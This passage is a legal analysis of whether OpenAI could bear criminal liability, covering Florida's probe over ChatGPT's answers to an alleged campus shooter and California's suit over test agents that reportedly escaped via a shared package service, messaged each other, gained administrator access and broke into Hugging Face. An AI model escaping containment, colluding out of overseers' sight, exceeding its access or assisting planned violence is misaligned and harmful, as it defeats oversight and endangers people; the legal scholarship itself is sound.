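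## Helping a user commit a crime: the Florida investigation of OpenAI

A chatbot user who plans a murder intends a crime, whereas nobody is known to have wanted one in the break-ins by AI agents. Prosecutors may then ask whether the company behind the chatbot shares the user's guilt. Florida has been investigating OpenAI on this basis since April 2026, because the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University had asked ChatGPT about guns, crowds and publicity. The state's theory is accomplice liability, under which anyone who helps or encourages a crime is guilty of it and can receive the same sentence as the person who commits it. In most cases, courts require that the helper meant the crime to succeed, so a shop that sells a kitchen knife is not normally liable for a crime committed with it.

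### What an accomplice must intend

The leading modern American case on accomplice liability, *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), arose from the sale of a pound of marijuana. The buyer punched one of the sellers and ran off with the drugs, and one of the sellers' group fired at him. Witnesses disagreed about who had fired, so prosecutors charged Justus Rosemond with using a gun in a drug deal, either as the gunman or as the gunman's accomplice. As Just Security notes, the Supreme Court held that an accomplice must do some act that advances the crime and must intend to help bring it about.

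The act can be small and relate to only part of the crime, so helping to sell the drugs was enough even if Rosemond never touched the gun. But the intent must cover the whole crime, so he had to know about the gun while he could still walk away. If he learned of it only when it went off, he had not intended to help with an armed drug deal.

Knowledge may not be enough to convict everyone who carries on helping. Rosemond was an active member of the group, and in a footnote the Court left open whether an outsider whose help is incidental could be guilty. Its example was a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how he will use the gun. A company whose chatbot answers a killer's questions is much more like the shop owner than like Rosemond.

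Two later cases are less favourable to prosecutors. Both were civil, but the Court applied principles from criminal law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They argued that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their sites and did too little to stop it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, because aiding a wrong requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in it. The companies had treated the group like any other user, and the relatives had shown no real connection between the sites and the attack. The Court said the result might differ if a business provided its service in an unusual way or sold especially dangerous goods.

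In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government alleged that American gun makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Court, again unanimous, said that an accomplice must take part in a crime as something he wishes to bring about, and held that this was at most indifference. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with, and failing to police one's dealers rarely counts as aiding their crimes. Mexico also pointed to guns with Spanish names and designs that appealed to cartels, but the Court noted that law-abiding customers liked them too.

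Neither decision binds a Florida court in a state prosecution. Still, both defendants won before trial, when the judges had to assume the factual allegations were true. A prosecutor with similar allegations would also have to prove them beyond a reasonable doubt.

English judges have been harder on the indifferent seller. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), Mr Justice Devlin said that a man who sells a gun knowing it is for a murder can be an accomplice, even if he cares only about the profit. Since *R v Jogee* (2016), the prosecution must prove that the accomplice intended to assist or encourage the crime, and foreseeing it is only evidence of that intention. The two cases are compatible, because a seller can intend to help a buyer without caring whether the victim dies.

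### Offences that require only belief

Some legislatures have created a lesser offence for people who help a criminal without sharing his aim. In New York, a person is guilty of criminal facilitation if he believes it probable that he is aiding someone who intends to commit a crime, provides the means or opportunity, and in fact helps that person commit a felony. The basic offence is a misdemeanour. If the helper believes the other person intends one of the most serious felonies, such as murder, and that felony follows, the maximum sentence is 15 years in prison.

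The gun shop owner who does not care would have little defence in New York. But the statute does not cover a seller who knows only that some of his customers are probably criminals, because the belief must concern a person he is aiding. In England, section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 creates a similar offence for someone who does an act that could assist a crime, believing that the crime will be committed and that his act will assist it. The offence applies even if the crime never happens, but the defendant has a defence if he shows that he acted reasonably.

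Florida has no general facilitation offence, so its prosecutors must use the ordinary rule for accomplices. Section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes treats anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime as a principal if someone commits or attempts it. The section does not mention a mental state, but Florida's standard jury instruction requires "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done".

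### The shooting and the state's two cases

The shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 killed two people, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, and wounded six. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) reported that the accused, Phoenix Ikner, a student there, faced two counts of first-degree murder and that prosecutors would seek the death penalty. His trial has been delayed until June 2027, according to *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026). Florida could charge OpenAI before then because an accomplice can be tried before the gunman, but the state would have to prove the murders as part of its case.

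*Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), which opened a separate civil suit, gives the most detailed public account of the chats. The state alleges that Ikner asked how many victims a school shooting would need to attract national attention, and that ChatGPT answered that fewer could be enough at a major college or if the shooter was a student. He also allegedly asked when the student union was busiest, whether one type of ammunition would work in another type of gun, and what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university. Minutes before the attack, the state says, ChatGPT explained how to operate the Glock handgun he was about to use.

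Most of these details are allegations from a lawsuit that Chabba's widow had filed against OpenAI three weeks earlier, and extracts from a long series of chats can make a pattern look more obvious than it was. However, prosecutors have reviewed the logs, and *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reported that state authorities gave a similar account of advice on the time, place, gun and ammunition.

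James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, announced a general investigation of OpenAI on 9 April 2026, as Fabbro (2026) reported in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Twelve days later he opened a criminal one. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office published a list of what it had subpoenaed:

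- policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, from March 2024 to April 2026;
- policies for the same period on cooperating with the police and reporting possible crimes;
- organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT staff for three dates, including the day of the shooting;
- OpenAI's public statements about the shooting.

These records would show who was responsible for handling threats and what the rules required of them. The published list does not include a request for records of whether anyone at OpenAI had seen Ikner's chats before the attack, which would matter more to an accomplice charge than any general policy. Prosecutors can issue further subpoenas and may have done so.

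OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, told Schneider that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available on the internet and had not encouraged illegal activity. She said the company had shared information with the police on its own initiative and was still cooperating.

The civil suit, filed on 1 June, names five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. It has ten counts, including negligence, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit repeatedly says that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" violence, but the state could win on negligence without proving that anyone at OpenAI meant to help a killer. In September, a federal judge returned the case to the state court in Highlands County, as Mealey's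 (2026) reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*.

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, as Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*. His evidence included the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI answered that it wanted to work with Florida on rules for the entire industry, "not just one company", according to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. The injunction request is the latest reported step in the civil suit.

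The criminal investigation was still under way on 8 September, when Uthmeier said he would also seek new criminal penalties for chatbot companies (Rohrer 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). The state has not announced a charge against OpenAI.

### Would a person face murder charges?

When he opened the criminal investigation, Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Like Ohm's comparison between an AI agent and an OpenAI employee, this hypothetical involves a mind, which the real case lacks. But even a person who gave ChatGPT's answers would not necessarily be guilty.

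If Ikner had put his questions to a telephone helpline and a different clerk had taken each call, none of the clerks would have committed a crime. Students ask when a building is busy, gun owners ask how a pistol works, and many people ask why some shootings get more coverage than others. But if one clerk took every call, remembered the earlier ones, and then explained how the gun worked to a caller who had just asked about a shooting on his own campus, a jury might well conclude that she knew what he was planning. It could then infer from her continued help that she meant him to succeed, though her lawyer would argue that she was careless or slow to understand.

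So the claim may be right about charges, which require much less evidence than a conviction. Whether it is right about guilt depends partly on how closely the questions followed one another and how much of the earlier conversation the model used to produce the later answers. The state's complaint describes a memory feature that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, but does not show what the feature had stored about Ikner.

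In the civil suit, Uthmeier has taken almost the opposite position. "Stop pretending it's human," he told OpenAI in a video about the injunction. The premise that it isn't human is a better starting point for a criminal case too, because only the company and its employees could be defendants.

### What Florida would have to prove about OpenAI

ChatGPT's answers could have assisted the murders even if, as OpenAI replied, the information was public. A man who reads a bus timetable to a burglar has helped him, even though the timetable is posted at every stop. The help also need not have been necessary. In an 1894 Alabama case, *State v. Tally*, a judge stopped a telegraph operator from delivering a warning to a man whose pursuers then killed him. The court held that making the killing easier was enough to make the judge an accomplice, even if the victim would have died anyway. By that standard,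 instructions for a gun minutes before its use could well be assistance. The answer about ammunition would count only if Ikner used it or was encouraged by it, and the remarks about publicity could count only as encouragement.

Florida would have more trouble proving that anyone at OpenAI knew about this user. No public evidence shows that an employee read the chats before the shooting. The company may have been sure that some user would ask for help with a murder, but that statistical knowledge is unlikely to be enough. *Taamneh* supports this, since the social media companies in that case knew in general that terrorists were using their sites and were still not held liable.

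In *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, an analysis for the law firm Jones Walker, Ramsden and Loring (2026) expect prosecutors to look for internal warnings, design decisions made despite them, and public assurances that contradicted them. They compare this with the evidence in a New Mexico case in which a jury found Meta civilly liable for harm to children. They also suggest that a developer could be criminally liable if it consciously ignored clear risks. That describes recklessness, which is enough for some offences but not for accomplice liability in Florida. Evidence of ignored warnings would therefore help the state much more with a charge based on the company's own conduct than with a claim that it was an accomplice to Ikner's crime.

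Even proof that somebody knew would not show that anyone wanted the shooting to happen, and the state has very little evidence that anyone did. Its complaint argues that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users and keep them talking because longer conversations bring in data and subscriptions. That may be true, but OpenAI did not profit from the shooting, which has brought it lawsuits and a criminal investigation. On the facts now public, an accomplice charge would probably fail.

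### Two changes to the facts

Suppose a reviewer at OpenAI had read the chats two days before the attack, decided that the user was probably planning a shooting, and flagged the account without telling the police. In most of the United States, a bystander has no general duty to report a planned crime, so silence alone would not make the company an accomplice. What it did with the account would matter more. Closing the account would end the company's help, but if the company left it open and ChatGPT went on answering, the company would resemble the gun shop owner in *Rosemond*. That comparison assumes that the reviewer's belief counts as the company's, which is a separate problem.

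A California appeal court considered a similar business in *People v. Lauria* (1967). Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court cleared him of conspiracy because he had no stake in their trade. He did not charge them more, and they were a small part of his business. But the court suggested that knowledge alone might be enough if the crime were a serious felony. A prosecutor using New York's facilitation law would not need to rely on that suggestion, because the reviewer already believed the crime was probable.

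Months before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI banned the attacker's ChatGPT account over violent content. It considered contacting the Canadian police but decided not to. Whether or not that decision was right, the ban makes it hard to argue that the company wanted to help the attacker.

Suppose instead that the company had sold its chatbot as a tool for planning attacks. It might know nothing about Ikner, but its advertising would show that it wanted customers like him to succeed. The publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, was in a similar position after a reader followed the book's instructions and murdered three people in 1993. For the purposes of an early ruling, the publisher conceded that it had intended to help criminals. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected the publisher's free speech defence and let the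 victims' families sue it for aiding the murders. The case was civil, but the court's reasoning about assistance would also apply in a prosecution.

Real businesses usually fall somewhere in between, and Just Security compares two of them. Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited advertisements for prostitution to disguise what they were selling and coached advertisers on getting past its own rules. Two of its officers pleaded guilty to federal charges, and a jury convicted three others on at least some counts. FedEx kept delivering for online pharmacies after repeated warnings that they were selling drugs illegally, but it gave them the same service as everyone else. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. ChatGPT is much closer to FedEx, because it is a general product that people mostly use lawfully. Florida could bring its case closer to the one against Backpage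 by showing that OpenAI had made a feature that was especially useful to violent users and had kept it for that reason.

Federal prosecutors have said they accept this distinction. In an August 2025 speech on digital assets, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that developers of "neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them.

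### Section 230 and the First Amendment

A company charged over what its chatbot produced may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, so someone defamed in a Facebook post can usually sue the post's author but not Facebook.

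Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, so it would not protect OpenAI from a federal charge. State criminal law has no such general exemption, and states cannot impose liability that is inconsistent with the section. In 2016, a California judge dismissed pimping charges against Backpage's chief executive on this ground. The later federal case did not face the same obstacle. In 2018, Congress allowed some state prosecutions over sex trafficking and prostitution, but it made no exception for murder.

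Florida's position therefore depends on whether ChatGPT's answers are information that somebody else provided. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider. Chabba's family argues that OpenAI is a provider because the chatbot itself generates the text, as Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT in Deadly Florida State University* explains. OpenAI could reply that the model draws on what other people have written and responds to what the user asks, much as a search engine displays an extract from a web page. Courts also often ask whether a service contributed to what makes the material unlawful, and a correct description of how a Glock works is not unlawful in itself.

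The family's reading fits the statute's wording better, because ChatGPT composes a new answer that nobody else wrote or chose to send. A chatbot that only quoted a manufacturer's manual would be a harder case. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, although Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) that AI-generated text might fall outside the protection.

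The First Amendment may give OpenAI another defence. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss claims against the chatbot company Character.AI on free speech grounds, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports. The widow's lawyers argue that free speech does not shield OpenAI either, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The Constitution does not protect speech that deliberately helps someone commit a particular crime, so in a prosecution this defence would often depend on intent.

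### Telegram and Grok in France

French law gives prosecutors a broader rule. Under article 121-7 of the Penal Code, an accomplice is anyone who *knowingly* helps someone prepare or commit a crime. The accomplice does not have to want the crime to succeed, so the gun shop owner who knows he is helping but does not care can be guilty. Since 2023, it has also been a specific offence in France, under certain conditions, for the operator of an online platform to knowingly allow people to trade in plainly illegal goods or content.

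Investigating magistrates relied on both rules against Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram. In August 2024 they placed him under formal investigation on suspicion of offences that included complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images and in drug trafficking. The authorities also accused Telegram of refusing lawful requests for information from investigators. Such refusals could help prove knowledge, because a company that has received a detailed police request can hardly claim it was unaware of the crime the request describes. Formal investigation is not a conviction, and the magistrates lifted Durov's travel restrictions in November 2025.

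The Paris investigation of X, Elon Musk's social media company, began in January 2025 with complaints about its algorithms. Prosecutors later extended it to Grok, X's built-in chatbot, after Grok produced posts in French denying the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. They then extended it to sexual deepfakes. In February 2026, police searched X's Paris offices, and prosecutors summoned Musk and the former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for voluntary interviews in April. Neither the Telegram case nor the X case had reached trial by then.

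Publishing Holocaust denial is itself a crime in France, so prosecutors investigating those posts do not have to connect Grok to anything a user did afterwards. They must still find a person or company legally responsible for the publication. The Florida shooting would be harder to prosecute in France, even under the broader rule on accomplices, because someone at OpenAI would have had to know that a user was preparing a murder.

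## Recklessness: proving that a company knew the risk and ran it

Recklessness is the least blameworthy mental state for which the prosecution must still prove what someone was actually thinking. It fits most failures by technology companies better than purpose or knowledge does, because the defendant need not have wanted or expected the harm. Under the Model Penal Code, the prosecution must prove all four parts of the definition: the defendant was aware of a risk, the risk was substantial, it was unjustifiable, and disregarding it was a gross departure from what a law-abiding person would have done in the defendant's position.

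### Awareness of the risk

In the leading English case, *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set light to some newspapers behind a shop, pushed them under a plastic bin and left, expecting the papers to burn out on the concrete. The fire spread to the shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The jury convicted them because, at the time, a defendant could be reckless without noticing a risk if an ordinary adult would have found it obvious. The House of Lords quashed the convictions and abandoned that test. Lord Bingham wrote that someone who genuinely does not perceive a risk may show "stupidity or lack of imagination", but that neither failing justified convicting him of a serious crime. A technology company is likely to plead lack of imagination when its product does something new.

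The US Supreme Court also required awareness in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of unwelcome Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The Court held that the Constitution required the state to prove at least recklessness, meaning that Counterman was aware that others could take the messages as threats of violence and sent them anyway.

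Taking precautions often shows that a defendant was aware of a risk. In *Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset v Shimmen* (1986), a martial arts student showing off to his friends aimed a kick close to a shop window and broke it. He said he had left a margin of two inches. The court held that he was reckless because he had seen a risk and merely thought he had made it as small as he could.

Similarly, OpenAI's attempt to keep its agents off the internet is good evidence that the company did not intend the break-in at Hugging Face, but it also suggests that somebody had thought about agents getting out. If the staff believed that the barrier removed the danger altogether, they were not reckless, however wrong they were. If they believed only that it made an escape unlikely, they were aware of a risk, and the remaining question is whether they should have taken it.

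### When a risk is substantial and unjustifiable

A risk can be substantial even when harm is unlikely. *Borden v. United States* (2021) was about whether a reckless assault counts as a "violent felony" when a court sentences someone for a later crime. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion explained that the harm need not be anywhere close to likely. A motorist who speeds through a crowded area can be reckless even though he will probably hit nobody.

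Whether the risk is justified depends on what might go wrong, what the defendant is trying to achieve, and how much it would cost to avoid the danger. Judge Learned Hand gave American civil courts a formula for weighing such risks in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under it, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss, which is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Criminal courts do not apply the formula, but it helps show how the factors interact.

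Suppose hacking agents have a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping a test and doing damage, and that running the test on a disconnected network would remove the risk for $50,000. In the table, a life is worth $10 million, a round figure of the kind US regulators use.

| What the agents might do | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Cost of avoiding it | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a small shop's website offline | $20,000 | $20 | $50,000 | Yes |
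| Disable an ambulance dispatch system, killing ten people | $100 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | No |
| The same, but criminals are already attacking dispatch systems and the test will find the flaw they use | $100 million | $100,000 | $50,000, plus a month's delay with one expected death ($10 million) | Yes |

The probability is the same in every row. A prosecutor who finds an internal estimate of one in 1,000 has therefore proved that the company knew of the risk, but not yet that it was reckless. Few jurors would do this arithmetic, and many would dislike a company that did, especially since the people at risk are not the ones who profit. A jury would also decide which benefits deserve weight, and the chance to launch before a competitor would count for little against ten lives.

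### A gross departure

English law requires only that taking the risk was unreasonable, and has no equivalent of the Code's fourth requirement. If the disconnected network in the second row had cost $95,000, leaving it out would still have been the wrong decision on the figures, but it would hardly have been a gross departure from how law-abiding people behave.

Companies will point to what their competitors do. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A developer that did the same could argue that it was no worse than the rest. This defence has limits, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost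 in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, though few competitors had fitted any. But that was a civil case about ordinary care, and common practice is a stronger defence to a criminal charge that requires a *gross* departure from acceptable conduct.

### Knowledge, negligence and accepting a result

In *Borden*, Kagan used examples of drivers to distinguish the mental states. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going knows he will hit the pedestrian. A commuter is reckless if he is late for work, decides to run a red light and hits a pedestrian he had not seen. If he had been daydreaming and never noticed the light, he would be negligent at most.

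Commentators on the AI break-ins sometimes set the bar for recklessness too high. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubted that a criminal case against OpenAI would succeed. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as having to "be substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead regardless. American civil courts use substantial certainty as a test for *intent*, and it is very close to practical certainty, the Code's test for knowledge. A prosecutor who had to prove only recklessness would need to show far less certainty than that. Calo's doubts about a prosecution are still reasonable, because even the federal offence of reckless damage requires intentional access.

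In Germany, Italy and many other civil-law countries, someone who foresees a possible result and accepts it acts with *dolus eventualis*, a form of intention that is enough for even the most serious kinds of homicide. Someone who foresees the result but seriously trusts that it will not happen is only negligent. English and American courts could call both of them reckless.

In a German case from 1955, two men planning to rob an acquaintance decided not to choke him with a leather belt because they feared it would kill him. They hit him with a sandbag instead. The sandbag burst, they used the belt after all, and he died. The Federal Court of Justice upheld their murder convictions, even though the men would have preferred him to live, because they had recognised the danger and gone ahead.

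Italian prosecutors tried this theory after a fire killed seven workers at ThyssenKrupp's steel plant in Turin in December 2007. The company had put off spending on fire safety there because it was about to close the plant. In 2011 a court convicted Harald Espenhahn, the head of the Italian subsidiary, of intentional homicide and sentenced him to sixteen and a half years. An appeal court reduced the offence to negligent homicide, and Italy's highest court agreed in 2014. An important consideration was whether he would have made the same decisions if he had been certain that people would die. The same consideration would probably help OpenAI's managers, since it is hard to believe they would have started the July test if they had been certain it would end in a break-in at another company.

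International criminal lawyers have a similar debate. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city although he knows it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. He dismisses concerns about errors, and the weapon destroys a school, though he did not want to kill children. A German court would ask whether he had reconciled himself to that possibility, whereas an American court applying the Code's definition of recklessness would ask whether he knew of the risk and whether his reasons for running it were good enough.

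### Whether jurors can tell knowledge from recklessness

The Code assumes that ordinary people can sort other people's mental states into its categories. Francis Shen and colleagues tested this in *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011). Volunteers read short stories in which a man called John harmed somebody purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or blamelessly. In some experiments they chose John's punishment on a scale from 0 to 9. In others they read the Code's definitions and matched each story to one of them.

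The volunteers were good at recognizing purpose, negligence and innocence, and they punished purposeful harm most. They were much worse at telling knowledge from recklessness. Even with the definitions in front of them, they correctly identified only about half of the stories about knowledge and about 40% of those about recklessness, and they punished the two similarly.

In *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014), Matthew Ginther and colleagues tested whether the wording caused the problem. They varied the instructions and the phrases that described John's thoughts, and found that wording considerably affected how well people separated the two states. Clearer drafting helped but did not remove the problem.

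The confusion matters most in homicide, where it can be the difference between murder and manslaughter. If an engineer had written that agents under test "could well" reach an ambulance service, some jurors might conclude that the engineer knew they would. The volunteers in the experiments had an easier task than real jurors in one respect, because they were told what John was thinking, while jurors have to work it out from emails and testimony. But jurors also discuss the case with one another and hear lawyers argue about the definitions, which might correct some mistakes.

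### What could prove awareness

A prosecutor needs evidence that the company knew about the particular risk. General alarm about AI is not enough, even when it comes from the company itself. According to the state of California, OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but a company can expect such attacks without believing that its own test on a given weekend might cause one.

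Developers' risk evaluations are more specific. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, requires extra safeguards at two risk levels, "High" and "Critical". The company treated GPT-5.6, the newest of its released models in the July test, as High for cybersecurity. That is strong evidence that staff knew the model could attack computers, but weaker evidence that they expected it to leave its test environment.

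The framework also requires safeguards against models that behave deceptively when the company uses them heavily in its own research, which is closer to what went wrong. Five months before the break-in, safety experts said that OpenAI had released an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without those safeguards. OpenAI answered that they were necessary only if a model with strong hacking skills could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*).

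A prosecutor could use that exchange to show that OpenAI had identified the dangerous combination in advance. The defence would say that the company had considered the danger and honestly concluded that its model did not present it. The July models worked on their own for days, so the outcome might depend on what staff had learned about them before the test began.

Several of the experts Nolan interviewed believed that the July models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not answer her questions about that. Even if the experts are right, breaking a voluntary policy is not a crime, and a company can break one without realising it. If somebody had argued in an email before the test that the model was already at the Critical level, that email would be far more damaging than the breach itself.

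Internal warnings are the classic evidence of recklessness. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in its civil suit that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. How much these would prove depends on what each one was about and who read it. A general complaint such as "We are moving too fast" might prove little, because a manager could hear it every week. But if she read that "the package server lets agents reach the internet", a specific fault she could quickly fix, and started the test anyway, the prosecution would have most of its case on awareness.

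Earlier incidents can be equally specific. In November 2026 the advocacy groups Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued five AI companies in California. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists some of the events that came to light after July, in which AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Like the July disclosures, the list matters mainly for later tests. Calo expects prosecutors to find anticipation easier to prove in future, saying it "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

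In early August, a group of state attorneys general added their own warning in a letter demanding that OpenAI keep its records of the break-in and stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it could run them safely (Knowles, 2026, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*). OpenAI had no legal duty to obey the letter, but a company that has received such a warning can hardly claim at a later trial that it was unaware of the danger.

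### California's suit against OpenAI

The most detailed public allegations about what OpenAI knew come from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. He served an investigative subpoena on the company on 30 September 2026 and sued it on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" and was not caused by "rogue" AI. The state says OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively to finish a task, but still ran them behind weak barriers with too little supervision. It also alleges that, during testing, OpenAI deliberately removed protections that it kept in its public products, and it blames a culture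 that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

According to the state, warnings accumulated for six weeks before the attack. YAC News reports that each agent had its own closed environment, but that OpenAI let many of them share a service for downloading software packages, which it had misconfigured. The agents used the service to pass messages to one another and, on 9 July, to escape to the public internet. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days.

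The state also alleges that this was one of many failures. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In one incident, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. The number of incidents that involved an outside computer is not public. Nor is the number that the company knew about before July, which would matter a great deal to a charge of recklessness.

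Part of the case is about deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. The state says the company never set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September, but the state says the pause ended six days later. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. YAC News reports that OpenAI answered a subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents.

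In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. The company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and it promised to keep working with Bonta's office. The point about other developers would help OpenAI argue that its conduct was not a gross departure from the norm. It would be less useful for arguing that OpenAI was unaware of the risk, because a problem the whole industry has recognised is hard to overlook. Much would depend on when each company recognised it.

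The suit is civil, and neither of its two claims requires proof of a crime. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state can win under it without showing that a company meant to deceive or harm anyone. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares, and a company's knowledge can matter there. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a lead paint case, a California appeal court required proof that the manufacturers actually knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use in homes. But the state would have to prove that knowledge only on the balance of probabilities.

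The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs that its agents had escaped. In a prosecution for recklessness, the verdict would depend on which it did, because only someone who has seen a sign can ignore it. The complaint also uses "foreseeable", a term from negligence that describes what a careful company would have expected. It alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, but not that anyone at the company knew the agents were inside Hugging Face during the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which suggests that nobody at OpenAI had known.

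A criminal charge would have been much harder to bring, because California's computer crime statute requires the offender to access a system knowingly. A civil court can also give Bonta what he seems to want most, an order that changes how OpenAI runs its tests. He is also asking for the return of money and profits from the alleged violations, and for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion.

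Marshall's investigation in Alabama is also civil. The subpoena he announced on 24 August concerns the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) refers to OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe. A prosecutor would have to decide whether OpenAI was unable or unwilling, though consumer law may not require Marshall to do so.

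### Does the test reward companies that do not look?

Awareness is easiest to prove against a company that searches for dangers and writes down what it finds. Suppose two developers release similar models, and each model later disables a hospital's computers. If only the first developer had tested for this and recorded a small risk, its report would become the prosecution's main exhibit, while the second could truthfully say it didn't know of the risk. The objection is that such a legal test gives companies a reason to stop looking, and recent events give this objection some support. The figure of more than 80 losses of control, now the best-known allegation against OpenAI, came from OpenAI itself. Anthropic found its own incidents by reviewing its records, which created evidence that a prosecutor could use if a later test went wrong.

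One reply is that deciding not to investigate a risk can be reckless. A restaurant owner who knows that shellfish often carries bacteria, and stops testing his oysters to save money, knows the risk even though he has no result for any particular oyster. Since July 2026, every developer of hacking agents has known that such agents can escape. This reply works only for familiar dangers. A company that fails to investigate an entirely new kind of danger may still not be found reckless, like the boys in *R v G*.

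Testing can also help a company's defence. Recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, and a developer that looked for a danger, found it and spent money on reducing it has good evidence that it behaved reasonably. A test report is most damaging to a company that read it and did nothing, and that company deserves less sympathy. The position is more difficult for a developer that can only partly fix a problem. Its decision to go ahead may have been sensible, but a jury will judge it after the harm has happened, when the risk looks larger.

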